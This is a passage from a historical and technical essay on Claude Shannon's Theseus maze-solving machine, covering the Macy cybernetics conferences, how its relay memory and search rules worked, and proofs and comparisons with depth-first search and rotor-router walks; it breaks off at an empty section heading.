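# Shannon's maze-solving machine and the early arguments over whether machines learn and have goals

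## The Macy meetings, relays and maze experiments before 1951

In March 1951 Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, brought a maze-solving machine to a scientific meeting in New York. Motors moved a sensing finger from square to square among movable partitions until it touched a goal. On the next run the finger went to the goal without a wrong turn. When the partitions were changed to block that route, the machine dropped it and searched again. A later version replaced the finger with a small wheeled mouse, moved by a magnet under the floor. Shannon called the maze-solving machine Theseus, a name that now usually refers to the mouse.

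The machine consisted of motors, wiring and electrical switches, and Shannon could explain what each part did. Yet its behaviour is easiest to describe in words used for animals and people: it looked for the goal, learned the way, remembered it and later forgot it. When it got stuck repeating the same motions, it was even called "neurotic". Most audiences would have taken such words as figures of speech. The Macy participants had spent five years asking whether memory and goal-seeking in living things might have a mechanical explanation, so it mattered to them whether the words applied literally. They did not formally debate the question at this meeting, though. The published discussion of the machine is mostly technical questions and jokes, and the serious disputes over purpose and learning took place in print during the 1940s and at the following year's meeting.

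### The Macy meetings

The occasion was the eighth of ten conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical philanthropy, sponsored between 1946 and 1953. Their subject was cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, a summary that draws mainly on the historians Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, lists three different titles for the first four meetings, all mixing the terms "feedback", "teleological mechanisms" and "circular causal systems". The members did not agree to use "cybernetics", the title of Wiener's recent book, until the sixth meeting, in 1949.

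Membership was by invitation. The group started with 21 core members, and a handful of guests joined them for particular meetings. Nine of the ten conferences took place at the Beekman Hotel in New York and the last in Princeton. Much of the time went on interruptions, as the others broke in on whoever was presenting a paper. The physiologist Gerard called the group the most provocative he was associated with.

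The Macy meetings brought together an odd mixture of people who needed something they could all talk about. The University of Illinois Archives find this common ground in a remark by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote in 1956 that cybernetics does not ask what a thing is but "what does it do?" An anthropologist and an engineer can both answer that question about their own material. The question also favours machines, since the answer is the same for a machine and an animal that do the same thing.

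At the first meeting, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson distinguished learning from learning to learn and asked whether a computer could do either. Participants seldom discussed learning after that. When Dupuy sorted the discussions at all ten conferences by topic, he got about fifty units. At most five concerned robots and similar machines, while the largest group, seventeen, dealt with whether a logic machine was a good model of both the brain and the computer. Shannon's maze was a small part of a crowded programme. Shannon attended three of the meetings as a guest rather than a core member, and on his first visit, in 1950, he talked about redundancy in printed English.

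Ten members spoke about the finger machine, and their fields, as listed by the American Society for Cybernetics, covered most of the group's range. Leonard Savage and Walter Pitts were mathematicians; Savage specialized in statistics and decisions, and Pitts in the logic of nerve networks. Julian Bigelow and Heinz von Foerster were electrical engineers. Ralph Gerard was a neurophysiologist, Henry Brosin a psychiatrist, and Warren McCulloch, who chaired all ten conferences, a neuropsychiatrist. Margaret Mead was an anthropologist and Lawrence Frank a social scientist. Hans Lukas Teuber was the only psychologist, although psychology was the discipline that had spent decades studying animals in mazes.

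According to the American Society for Cybernetics, neither Wiener nor the mathematician John von Neumann attended the eighth conference or any after it, although later accounts tend to place Wiener at the centre of everything the group did. The society warns that its lists of core members depend on what historians happened to note, but McCulloch also recorded Wiener's absence. In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, which he wrote for the last meeting in 1953, McCulloch wished that Wiener "were still with us" and reported that Wiener was busy with relativity.

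Wiener's close colleagues Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who had written a 1943 paper about purpose with him, did attend in 1951. Herbert Birch, a guest who studied animal communication, proposed to keep the term "true communication" for exchanges that involve anticipation, intention and learning, and to call everything simpler mere behaviour. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected that these were ambiguous, mentalist notions. Another guest, Donald MacKay, suggested that an automaton might reason from experience if it tried things at random, and Savage replied that randomness could only make it worse at solving problems. So participants were already arguing over the vocabulary of learning and intention during the two-day meeting, apart from Shannon's machine.

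### The transcripts as evidence

Almost everything known about what the members said comes from the published transactions, which have large gaps. Umpleby (2008) notes in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* that only the last five conferences have written proceedings. The tenth volume has papers but no discussion, because Teuber thought the talk so empty that he threatened to resign as an editor if anyone printed it. Printed discussion therefore survives from only four of the ten meetings, the sixth to the ninth, which happen to include the one where the finger machine was presented.

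Von Foerster, Mead and Teuber edited the transcriptions. Von Foerster had joined the group only in 1949, and he later said that the others gave him the job partly so that he could practise his English. All three editors were among the ten people who discussed Shannon's machine, so they were editing a conversation they had taken part in. There is no sign that they distorted it, but because the text was edited, a joke or half-sentence in it may not match what was said.

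McCulloch pointed to a more serious bias. As chairman he watched faces, guessed who disagreed and gave that person the floor, at first by accident and later on purpose. People who were content kept quiet. "Of those who understood and agreed the transaction reveals nary a trace," he wrote, and he conceded that transcribing the discussions sometimes led to misunderstandings and altercations rather than agreement. So if nobody in the transcript objects to the word "learned" for the finger machine, we can't tell whether the members accepted it, took it as a pleasantry or were thinking about the wiring.

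Later testimony does little to fill this gap. Early in his research for *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims (1991) tried to contact as many of the participants as he could, but he chose to write about the social scientists and psychiatrists rather than the engineers, and most of the participants had died by the time he wrote his preface. The transcript is good evidence of what people asked Shannon and how he answered, but much weaker evidence of what those present believed.

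### Relays and feedback

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. A small current through a coil pulls a metal contact shut, which lets a second current flow in another circuit. On a workshop saw, for example, pressing the start button sends current through a coil, which closes the contacts and starts the saw. One of the contacts also feeds the coil itself, so the relay stays shut after the user lets go, until the stop button or a power cut breaks the circuit. While it stays shut, the relay shows that somebody pressed the button. This is the simplest sense in which electrical equipment can store something about the past, and it can be explained without reference to a mind.

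A relay is either open or closed. Two relays have four possible combinations and three have eight, so a modest number of relays can store a fair amount of information. Relays can also perform simple logic. If two contacts are wired one after the other, current flows only when both are closed; if they are on separate parallel branches, current flows when either is closed. Shannon had shown in his 1937 master's thesis that the algebra logicians use for "and", "or" and "not" describes such circuits exactly, which allowed engineers to design them on paper. Telephone exchanges ran on relays, and Bell Laboratories had plenty of them.

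Feedback is an arrangement in which the result of an action affects the next action. McCulloch defined it as "an alteration of input by output". For example, a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker picks up the loudspeaker's sound, which comes out louder and enters the microphone again. The returning signal adds to the original one, so the sound grows on each trip round the loop and becomes a howl within a second or so.

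Negative feedback works against the change that triggers it. McCulloch's examples include the governor of a steam engine and the automatic volume control of a radio. The volume control turns the amplification down when a station is strong and up when it fades, which keeps the loudness roughly constant. The further the loudness drifts, the stronger the correction. McCulloch said that such feedback fixes a state "to be sought by the system". "Sought" is a word for creatures that want things, but he used it in an engineering definition. He had some justification, because the 1943 paper, according to his summary in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, had concluded that negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour.

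McCulloch recalled that by the end of the fifth meeting, the group had come to see that feedback was important for the information it carried about the results of an action so far, and that the amount of energy returned hardly mattered. In Shannon's maze, a finger touching a partition sends back very little energy, but enough for the circuit to register that the path is blocked.

### "As if" and "is"

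For McCulloch, the relay was both a useful component and a model of the nerve cell, which either fires or does not. According to its abstract, *The Brain Computing Machine* (McCulloch, 1949) shows how the brain "may be likened to" a digital computing machine made up of "ten billion relays called neurons". The wording begins as a comparison but ends by treating neurons as actual relays, with "neuron" only a name for them.

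At the seventh Macy conference, in March 1950, a year before he watched Shannon's machine, Gerard complained that the group had begun to present its guesses as facts. McCarty (2022) quotes the passage in *the slippery cliff*. Gerard said the group had begun in an "as if" spirit, in which anybody could offer an idea, silly or not, for the others to use. Then, "rather sharply it seemed to me", the members had started to talk in an "is" idiom, saying much the same things as though they were true. He asked speakers to label their guesses as guesses, since members of such a mixed group couldn't check claims from each other's fields, and he worried about giving "a spurious certainty to a credulous audience" outside.

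Gerard's quoted words are general and mention neither brains nor machines. It is a fair guess, though, that he was reacting to members who had gone from saying the brain behaves as if it were a machine to saying that it is one. The words opened his talk on digital notions in the central nervous system, in which he argued that the brain works more by continuous quantities than by on-off signals. The American Society for Cybernetics traces his irritation largely to magazine articles that had presented the group as the advance party for a fusion of man and machine.

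Gerard's warning was about describing living things as machines. People could make the same mistake when describing Shannon's maze machine in terms used for animals, by going from "it moves as if it had learned" to "it has learned."

### Rats in mazes

A machine running a maze in 1951 would have reminded people of rats. Willard Small, at Clark University in Massachusetts, had put rats into a copy of the Hampton Court hedge maze around 1900, and the maze soon became standard equipment in psychology. Mazes appealed to psychologists because learning cannot be observed directly, but right and wrong choices in a maze can be counted. The experimenter can also set the same series of choices again the next day. Rats suit the work because they are cheap, take readily to narrow passages and will run for food.

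In the usual procedure, the experimenter placed a hungry rat in a box at the start of the maze, opened the door, and recorded how long it took to reach the food and how many errors it made by entering blind alleys. After some days both figures fell, which experimenters took as evidence of learning. Errors are the better guide to whether the rat knows the route, because time also depends on how hungry it is and whether it stops to wash.

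Even the error count can understate what a rat has learned. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, at the University of California, ran one group of hungry rats with food at the end of the maze every day, a second group with none, and a third that found food only from the eleventh day. For ten days the third group made many more errors than the rats that were fed. The day after its first meal, its errors dropped to about the level of the group that had eaten all along. These rats had evidently learned a good deal about the maze before they were fed. Tolman concluded that an animal can learn a layout without a reward and use it once there is a reason to. Psychologists who held that rewards form habits disagreed, and the dispute was still going on when Shannon built his machine.

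A falling error curve shows that something in the animal has changed, but not what. The finger machine would have produced such a curve, with many errors on the first run and none on the second. Altering the maze is a more revealing test, and psychologists had tried it early on. In work published in 1908, Harvey Carr and John Watson trained rats until they ran a maze smoothly. When the researchers shortened one of the straight passages, the rats ran into the end wall at full speed.

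## How the maze-solving machine worked

When someone put a partition in its way, the machine's finger ran into it, much as Carr and Watson's rats ran into the end wall. The finger then backed off, turned and tried another side of the square. Only a few rules, wired into about 75 relays, produced this behaviour.

Shannon described the finger machine at length twice, in his talk to the Macy meeting and in a typescript called "Theseus—A Maze-Solving Machine", which he probably wrote for Bell Laboratories around 1950. The printed transcript of the talk describes an important search rule only briefly, but *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine* (Sugimoto, 2010) gives it in full from the typescript. Shannon left nothing so detailed about the mouse version, which historians know from magazine articles, later letters and the machine itself, now in the MIT Museum.

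### The finger machine

The maze was a five-by-five grid of squares. The operator could separate any two neighbouring squares by stretching a wire between them, as long as every square kept at least one open side. The grid had 40 places for these partitions, not counting the outer wall.

One motor drove a carriage east and west. A long screw on the carriage reached across the maze from north to south, and a second motor moved the finger along it, so together the motors could move the finger to any square. When the finger touched a partition, it closed an electrical circuit and the motors took it back to the centre of the square. Each square had a socket at its centre, and the operator chose the goal by pinning a round piece of metal into one. When the finger touched this piece, a lamp lit, a bell rang and the motors stopped.

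Fifty of the relays formed the memory, two for each square, just enough to distinguish north, east, south and west. Each pair stored only the direction in which the finger had last left that square, called its remembered direction. The other 25 or so relays ran the machine. Some held the side from which the finger had entered the current square, some matched the direction in which it was moving, and the rest carried out the rules. These 25 or so relays were too few to hold a map of the 40 possible partitions, so the machine had no plan of the maze.

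### The mouse version

Shannon seems to have kept the main circuits for the later version and changed how the machine touched the maze. Neither the Library of Congress nor MIT holds a circuit diagram of the mouse, so this is Sugimoto's inference. But the typescript on the finger machine already contains the idea of replacing the finger with a magnetically controlled mouse.

A metal floor now covered the mechanism, with thin aluminium partitions standing in slots. An electromagnet under the floor replaced the finger. The mouse was a small wooden body on three wheels with a bar magnet inside, and it followed the electromagnet wherever the motors took it. Time's *Mouse with a Memory* said in May 1952 that "His brains are outside him". When the mouse's copper whiskers touched a partition, current flowed from the partition through the whiskers to the floor, and the circuit registered that side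 as blocked. Small magnetic switches under the floor detected where someone had put the mouse down, so that the electromagnet could move to that spot and take hold of it.

The mouse took a minute or two to find the goal in a new maze and 12 to 15 seconds to reach it on the next run, according to a July 1952 article in the journal *Electrical Engineering* (reprinted on the Cyberneticzoo website's page *1952*). Sugimoto gives the same 12 to 15 seconds for the finger machine, but that figure comes from *Life* magazine's article on the mouse. The journal article also credits the mouse with solving "more than a million million" different mazes. Each of 40 slots is either empty or filled, which gives 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 million million, arrangements. Some of those wall the goal off completely, so the claim slightly overstates the number of mazes the mouse could solve.

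The sources give different numbers of relays. The *Electrical Engineering* article lists 40 for controlling the movements and 50 for the memory. A Bell System staff magazine put the total at nearly 100, and Shannon's October 1953 survey, *Computers and Automata*, gives "about 110". Shannon may have added relays over time, or people may have counted different parts of the equipment. The 50 memory relays are again two for each square, which suggests that the mouse version stored the same information as the finger machine.

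Some modern descriptions of the memory differ from the typescript, which describes a direction stored for each square. MIT Technology Review's *Mighty mouse* and ZKM's *Theseus. Mouse with a Memory*, a museum page about a 1952 Bell Laboratories film, both describe a relay switching off to record a wall whenever the whiskers touched one. Fifty relays could hold a map of 40 partitions, but the machine would have needed more circuits to work out a route from it. With a stored direction in each square, it only had to read two relays and move. Nothing suggests that Shannon replaced the stored directions when he replaced the finger.

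MIT Technology Review also describes the mouse as turning clockwise, whereas the finger turned counterclockwise. Without a diagram, it is hard to rule out that Shannon reversed the direction, but this would not affect whether the search succeeds.

### When Shannon built the two versions

The finger machine existed by 4 March 1951, when Hendrik Bode, the director of mathematics at Bell Laboratories, signed off a charter for a committee on digital computers. Sugimoto reports that Bode mentioned in it the maze-solving machine that Shannon had recently made. The date Shannon began work on it is less certain. The typescript has no date, and the Library of Congress's guide to the collection, *Claude Elwood Shannon Papers* (Brooks, 2011), lists the whole "Theseus" folder as undated. The Cyberneticzoo page *1950* dates its construction to that year, but only as its author's belief. Bode's "recently"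 fits 1950 or the first weeks of 1951.

Sources often date the mouse to 1950 too, including MIT Technology Review and *Replica of Theseus*, a page by HNF, a German computer museum that has a working copy. Sugimoto places both versions around 1950, citing a letter that Shannon wrote in 1982. The earliest firm evidence is from March 1952, when *Popular Science* printed time-lapse photographs of the mouse, so it must have been running by the winter before. *Time* covered it in May and *Life* in July, and the Bell Laboratories film dates from the same year.

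There are also reasons to doubt that the mouse existed in March 1951. In the typescript it is only an idea, and Shannon took the finger machine to New York, though the mouse would have been a better demonstration. Edmund Berkeley, a writer on computers, wanted a maze-solver for his collection of small robots, and Shannon wrote two pages of notes to help him and the brothers Ivan and Bert Sutherland, who began designing it in 1951. According to the Cyberneticzoo page *1953*, Berkeley's plans for the robot, which he called Franken, followed the finger machine. The finger machine therefore most likely dates from 1950 or very early 1951, and the mouse from between the spring of 1951 and the beginning of 1952. The 1950 date given for the mouse is probably that of the finger machine.

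Nobody seems to know how many maze-solvers there were. Bell Laboratories built several for demonstrations, and the whereabouts of the finger machine are unknown. Accounts also differ on where Shannon built the original. Sheldon Hochheiser, AT&T's historian, told MIT Technology Review that Shannon built it at home with help from his wife Betty, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, while Sugimoto says Shannon built both versions at the laboratories.

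### The search rules

The machine had two sets of rules. It used the exploration strategy until it found the goal and the goal strategy afterwards.

During exploration, the circuit reads the direction stored for the square that the finger has just entered. The finger turns 90 degrees counterclockwise from that direction and tries to leave. If it hits a partition, it returns to the centre, turns another 90 degrees counterclockwise and tries again. The order is always north, west, south, east and back to north, but the starting point varies. When the finger gets out, the square's two relays store the direction it took in place of the old one.

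The one exception is that, in the first round of choices, the finger skips the side it came in by. If every other side is blocked, it goes round a second time, and that side is then allowed.

In Sugimoto's example, the finger left a square by its east side on its last visit and now enters from the south. A quarter turn counterclockwise from east is north, so the finger tries north first, then west if north is blocked. It skips south, where it just came from, and tries east again. If east is now blocked, it tries north and west a second time and then goes back out to the south. The finger needs this second round to leave a dead end, where the only way out is the side it entered from.

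Shannon added the skip while developing the machine. Before that, the finger tended to go straight back the way it had come and search large parts of the maze again, and solving a maze took about three times as long.

The partitions, the goal, the starting square and the directions already stored in the relays determine every move the machine makes, so the same setting always produces the same run. The machine makes its trials in a fixed order, although an AT&T research manager quoted by MIT Technology Review speaks of "random trial and error".

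When the finger touches the goal, a relay switches the machine to the goal strategy. The finger now leaves each square in the remembered direction, without first making a quarter turn. These directions lead to the goal from any square the finger visited on the way, and they cannot contain a loop, because the machine keeps only the last direction in which the finger left each square. If a partition blocks the remembered direction, the finger turns counterclockwise and tries the next side.

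The two strategies can be compared by numbering north 0, west 1, south 2 and east 3, with 0 following 3. If the remembered direction is *r*, exploration tries *r* + 1, *r* + 2, *r* + 3 and finally *r*, leaving out the side of entry the first time round. The goal strategy tries *r* first and then *r* + 1, *r* + 2 and *r* + 3. The main difference between searching for the goal and going to it is therefore where the sequence starts.

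If someone moves the partitions or the goal, a finger following the goal strategy can repeat its remembered directions in a circle for ever. Shannon used a move counter to stop this. A route through 25 squares that enters no square twice has at most 24 moves, so if the finger has made 24 moves without reaching the goal, the old directions no longer work. The counter then returns the machine to exploration. In his typescript, Shannon calls this part the "discouragement circuit".

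### A worked example

A maze of six squares is enough to show both strategies. In the diagram a line joins two squares wherever there is an opening between them:

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|     |     |
4     5     6
```

North is at the top. The finger starts in square 4, the goal is in square 6, and every remembered direction is initially north.

| Move | Square | Came in by | Remembered direction | Sides in the order the finger takes them | Goes to | New direction |
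|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (start) | north | west, south and east blocked; north open | 1 | north |
| 2 | 1 | south | north | west blocked; south skipped; east open | 2 | east |
| 3 | 2 | west | north | west skipped; south open | 5 | south |
| 4 | 5 | north | north | west, south and east blocked; north skipped; west, south and east blocked again; north open | 2 | north |
| 5 | 2 | south | south | east open | 3 | east |
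| 6 | 3 | west | north | west skipped; south open | 6 | south |

The finger visits squares 4, 1, 2, 5, 2, 3 and 6 in that order, making six moves and hitting partitions or the outer wall ten times. Square 5 is a dead end, and going in and out of it takes two moves. When the finger returns to square 2, the relays for that square hold "south", the direction of the dead end. A quarter turn counterclockwise from south is east, so the finger moves on to square 3, and "east" replaces "south" in the relays.

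On the second run the finger starts in square 4 again and follows the direction stored for each square, going north to 1, east to 2, east to 3 and south to 6. It makes these four moves without touching a wall. The machine dropped the detour to square 5 without checking the first run for mistakes, because a later exit from square 2 had overwritten the earlier one.

Without the skip, the finger needs 20 moves to reach the goal in the same maze, instead of six. It enters square 1 from the south, tries west, finds it blocked, and goes straight back south to where it started. Before it reaches the goal, it goes back to square 4 three times and into the dead end twice. It still ends up with the same directions along the route. The increase in moves happens to be close to the factor of three that Shannon found on the full-sized machine.

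### Why exploration always reaches the goal

In the 1952 film, Shannon told viewers that the mouse's method was mathematically certain to "solve any possible maze". Then, as MIT Technology Review describes, he shut the mouse in a single square. The joke illustrated the guarantee's one condition, that an open path must lead from the start to the goal.

Suppose the finger never reaches the goal. It can't get stuck, because it can always leave a square by the side it came in by, even if only in the second round. So it keeps moving for ever, and since there are only 25 squares, it must visit at least one of them infinitely often. Call one such square A, and let B be any neighbour that an open side connects to A.

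Each time the finger leaves A, the remembered direction there has moved counterclockwise by at least a quarter turn, so over any four visits it passes through all four directions, including the one that faces B. That side is open, so when its turn comes the finger leaves through it and enters B, unless the skip applies. The skip applies only if the finger has just come from B. Either way, the finger has been in B at least once during those four visits. Since the finger keeps returning to A forever, it also keeps returning to B.

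The same reasoning applies to B's neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on through every square the finger could reach. One of those squares is the goal, so the finger must have reached it, which contradicts the supposition.

The proof holds whatever the relays stored at the start, so the operator could set up a new maze without clearing the memory of the old one. Leftover directions might lengthen the search but could not make it fail. The proof also holds for larger grids and for mazes with any number of loops.

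The argument doesn't give a useful estimate of speed, though. One visit to B for every four to A becomes one in sixteen for the next square along, so the implied limit for a long path is enormous. The real machine needed far fewer steps. According to Sugimoto, a typical solution took between 100 and 200, counting each square entered as a step. Even the hardest maze, with the worst starting square and the worst directions in memory, took fewer than 1,000. If the mouse also needed 100 to 200 steps, the minute or two it took in 1952 works out at one or two steps a second.

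### Wall-following and depth-first search

A much older way to get through a maze is to keep one hand on the wall and walk. This works in a maze without loops if the start and goal are both inside it, because the walls then form one connected piece and the hand eventually passes every part of them. It can fail in a maze with loops. For example, if the goal is in the middle of a three-by-three block of squares with no inner partitions, a walker who starts in a corner with a hand on the outer wall will circle the eight outer squares for ever.

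Under Shannon's rule, the finger always turns the same way, as a wall-follower does, but it turns from the remembered direction rather than the direction in which it has just arrived. A wall-follower that enters a square by the same side always leaves by the same side. Because the remembered direction changes during the search, the finger can make a new choice on a later visit. In the open block of nine squares, with all memories at north and the start at the bottom left, the finger goes along the bottom row, up one square on the right, and then west into the middle on its fourth move.

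*Ariadne and Theseus* (2024), a mathematical paper on exploring unknown networks, identifies the mouse's algorithm as depth-first search. In this method, the explorer marks passages as it goes, turns back when it meets a place it has already visited, and retreats from a junction only after trying every other branch. It uses each passage at most once in each direction, so a maze with *m* passages takes at most 2*m* moves, including the return to the start. A five-by-five grid with no partitions has 40 passages, so the search would take at most 80 moves. Shannon's machine typically took 100 to 200, more than depth-first search could need on this grid.

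The six-square maze also shows how the machine's method differs from depth-first search. If the goal is in square 5 instead of square 6, and the memory of square 2 starts at south, the finger leaves square 2 to the east, visits squares 3 and 6, and comes back. The next open side counterclockwise from east is west, so the finger goes all the way back to square 4 before it tries the opening to square 5, which it reaches after 11 moves. A depth-first explorer that went east first would try square 5 as soon as it returned to square 2, and would arrive after seven moves. But it would have to keep track of which branches it had already tried, and two relays per square can't store both that and the direction of the last exit.

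### The rotor-router walk

The rule most similar to Shannon's appeared in mathematics some forty years later, in the rotor-router walk. Every junction of a network has a pointer, called the rotor, and a fixed cyclic order of the ways out. *The Cover Time of Deterministic Random Walks* (Friedrich, 2010) describes a particle that leaves each junction in the direction of the pointer, which then turns to the next way out. Shannon's machine turned the pointer before the move, but this difference affects only how one describes the initial setting. Without the skip, the finger machine explores by a rotor-router walk, with the two relays of each square as the rotor.

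*Euler tours and unicycles in the rotor-router model* (2013) recounts that researchers in different fields had independently introduced the rotor-router model over the previous two decades. Physicists arrived at it through sandpile models and called it "self-directing walk" or "Eulerian walkers". Others called it the Propp machine, after the mathematician James Propp, who wanted a deterministic substitute for random movement. *Traversing Directed Eulerian Mazes* (2002) applies a version of the model to mazes. A simple robot finds its way using one pebble at each junction, which marks a position in a circular list of exits. The pebble serves much the same purpose as Shannon's pair of relays.

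The simple proof sets no limit on the number of moves, but *The range of a rotor walk* (2014) proves that the walk visits every junction within *D* × *E* moves, whatever the initial setting of the rotors. *E* is the number of passages, counting each direction separately, and *D* is the number of moves on the shortest route between the two junctions that are farthest apart. In a five-by-five grid without partitions, *D* is 8 and *E* is 80, so the finger would enter every square within 640 moves. If the partitions form a single winding corridor through all 25 squares, *D* is 24 and *E* is 48, and the limit is 1,152.

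These figures apply to the rule without the skip. They are of the same order as Shannon's limit of 1,000 for the finished machine, but they do not prove it, because the skip changes the walk considerably. Suppose that the finger starts at one end of the winding corridor, the goal is at the other, and the memories have the worst possible setting. Without the skip, the finger turns back at each new square, returns to the start, and gets one square further on the next trip. It first reaches the *k*th square beyond the start after *k*<sup>2</sup> moves, so it reaches the goal after 24<sup>2</sup>, or 576, moves. With the skip, it can't turn back in a corridor, so it arrives in 24. Junctions reduce the advantage, which is why Shannon's overall saving was closer to a factor of three.

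The skip also changes what happens when the maze has no goal. *Lock-in Problem for Parallel Rotor-router Walks* (2014) cites a 2003 result that a single rotor-router walk always settles into a fixed circuit, in which it uses every passage exactly once in each direction. Shannon's finger does not always do this. In a ring of four squares, it keeps going round in the same direction for as long as the motors run. It still enters every square, as the proof requires, but it uses each passage in only one direction.

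A finger that turned at random would also have found any reachable goal eventually, with probability 1, but no fixed number of moves would have been guaranteed to be enough. Savage's dismissal of randomness at the Macy meeting is too strong for mazes, at least if the comparison is with the plain rotor rule. Friedrich found that a rotor-router walk can cover a network faster than a random walk, more slowly, or equally fast, depending on the network's shape.

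## What the machine remembered and what it forgot

In a description quoted by MIT Technology Review, Shannon wrote that the machine was capable of "remembering the solution, and also of forgetting it" when the situation changes. Telephone engineers already used the term "memory". Sugimoto lists an unpublished paper from September 1949 in which Shannon analysed the memory requirements of a telephone exchange. An engineer who said that an exchange remembered a dialled number meant only that some relays stayed set until the call went through.

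In everyday speech, "memory" covers several abilities. A relay holds a state when it stays closed after somebody lets go of the button. A bus driver has stored a route and can drive it again. A person who recalls getting lost last Tuesday remembers an event. It is possible to have one of these abilities without another, since most people know the way to the shops without recalling any particular walk there. The finger machine held states and stored a route that it could use, but it kept almost no record of what had happened to it.

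### The field of arrows

Shannon told the Macy meeting to think of the memory as a vector field, which here means an arrow in every square. Each arrow is the remembered direction, the way the finger last left that square. In the six-square maze described earlier, the first run from square 4 to the goal in square 6 leaves these arrows:

```
1 → 2 → 3
↑   ↑   ↓
4   5   goal
```

The finger took a wrong turn into square 5, the dead end, but the arrow it left there is useful because it points back out towards the route. If an operator puts the finger down in square 5, it will go north, east and south to the goal without touching a wall.

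On the full-sized machine, 25 arrows with four directions each give 4<sup>25</sup>, or 2<sup>50</sup>, possible settings of the 50 relays, about 1.1 quadrillion. The relays can hold any of these, but very few would guide the finger anywhere useful. In a grid without partitions, only 557,568,000 settings of the other 24 arrows, about one in 500,000, lead to a given goal from every square. This count comes from the Matrix-Tree Theorem, a classical result that *Chip-Firing and Rotor-Routing on Directed Graphs* (Holroyd, Levine and colleagues, 2008) proves using rotor-router walks. Because a stored route is such a rare state, something in the search has to produce it.

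### Why the arrows contain no loops

If we number the moves of the search in order and write in each square the number of the move on which the finger last left it, the numbers always go up along the arrows. In the example, square 4 gets 1, square 1 gets 2, square 5 gets 4, square 2 gets 5 and square 3 gets 6. Along the arrows from square 4 the numbers run 1, 2, 5, 6, and from square 5 they run 4, 5, 6.

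This holds in any maze. Suppose a square has the number *n*, meaning that the finger last left it on move *n*. On that move the finger followed the arrow into a neighbouring square. If that neighbour was not the goal, the finger left it on move *n* + 1, and perhaps again later, so the neighbour's number is at least *n* + 1. Each arrow therefore leads either to the goal or to a square with a higher number. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a loop would have to return to a lower number.

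A route that never repeats a square must end somewhere. Every square the finger visited has an arrow leading to another visited square, except the goal, where the finger stopped. So the route ends at the goal. In a maze of 25 squares, it takes at most 24 moves, which is the number Shannon set the move counter to.

The proof holds whichever side the finger tries first. Any search that stored the last exit from each square would leave a route without loops, though not necessarily a short one. Holroyd and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the rotor-router walk.

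None of the machine's 50 memory relays records where the goal is. The arrows in the visited squares lead to the goal only because the finger stopped there. *Spiral Structures in the Rotor-Router Walk* (2015) describes a tree of arrows that always point towards the walker's current position, and the finger's arrows do the same during its search. If the operator had cut the motors halfway through, the arrows in the visited squares would have led to wherever the finger stood.

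The guarantee covers only squares that the finger visited during the search. The relays for the other squares still hold whatever directions they held before. According to the 1952 article in *Electrical Engineering*, when the mouse version was set down in an unfamiliar part of the maze, it explored until it reached a familiar part and then went directly to the goal.

### The way back

The machine could not reverse its route. Shannon explained to the meeting that the arrows give a single path forwards, but following them backwards leads to branch points. In the diagram, for example, the arrows from squares 1 and 5 both point into square 2, so the memory does not show which one the finger came from.

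Suppose the finger starts its first run in square 5 instead of square 4, again with every arrow at north. It now visits squares 5, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 5, 2, 3 and 6, which takes nine moves instead of six, but it leaves the same arrows as the run from square 4. Someone who inspected the relays afterwards could not tell where the finger had started or how many times it had gone into the dead end. They could infer that it last left square 1 before it last left square 2, but not the order of events on separate branches, such as the last exits from squares 1 and 5.

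A full record of every move would have needed far more equipment. At two relays per move, a search of 200 moves would have taken 400 relays, and one of nearly 1,000 moves almost 2,000. The finger machine had about 75 relays in all, and the few that stored which side the finger had entered a square from kept that information only until the next move.

McCulloch compared the machine to a man who knows a town well enough to get from any place to any other, but doesn't always remember how he went. The comparison describes the machine's forgetting very well, but it overstates the machine's ability to get around. A man who knows a town can choose his destination, while all the machine's arrows led to one square.

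The operator could have made the old starting square the new goal and let the finger search for it. But the machine stored only one arrow per square, so wherever the return route shared squares with the original, the new arrows would have replaced the old ones.

This makes Theseus an awkward name. Time called the mouse cleverer than the Greek hero, "who could not trust his memory" and had to unwind a ball of string. The string marked the way out of the labyrinth, which the relays did not record. Depth-first search also needs a record of the way back, which is another reason not to follow *Ariadne and Theseus* in equating the mouse's method with it.

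A list of possible patents in Shannon's typescript seems to suggest otherwise. In Sugimoto's Japanese summary, one item is a machine that can solve a maze and go back along its path. If Shannon's own word was "retrace", he may have meant that the machine could follow the path again from the beginning, which it did. Otherwise, he may have had an improved machine in mind.

### Walls and turning points

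Partitions block the finger and openings let it through in both directions, so a machine with a map of the walls would have had the information it needed to return. Shannon's answer about going backwards is therefore strong evidence against the later accounts in which the relays recorded walls.

MIT Technology Review's *Of Mice Men and Computers* describes the mouse as repeatedly testing for walls and leaving behind a "map of open and closed switches". The finger and the mouse did detect walls, but a collision only made the circuit try the next side. In the first run of the six-square example, the finger hits partitions or the outer wall ten times, and the memory records none of these collisions. An arrow shows that one side of a square was open when the finger last left, but not whether the other three sides were open.

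In the diagram, square 2 has an arrow even though the route runs straight through it. This contradicts *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on compact ways of writing instructions for moving through grids, which says the relays marked only the points where the mouse should change direction. An operator could put the mouse down in the middle of a straight corridor it had already visited, and it would set off the right way. If the relays had stored only the turning points, the circuit could not have determined which end of the corridor to send the mouse toward.

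Other accounts are more accurate. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter in Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, describes the relays as storing the directions of the right path, though they also stored directions for squares off the path. *Shannon's Mouse*, an online simulation, draws on the notes that Shannon wrote for Berkeley in 1951. In the simulation, the circuit stores the direction of the last exit and updates it on every move, which agrees with the typescript. The relays lost many successful moves, though *Time* wrote that they "remember all his successful moves". For example, the finger's move from square 2 into the dead end succeeded because no wall stopped it, but the next exit from square 2 overwrote it.

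### Tolman's cognitive map

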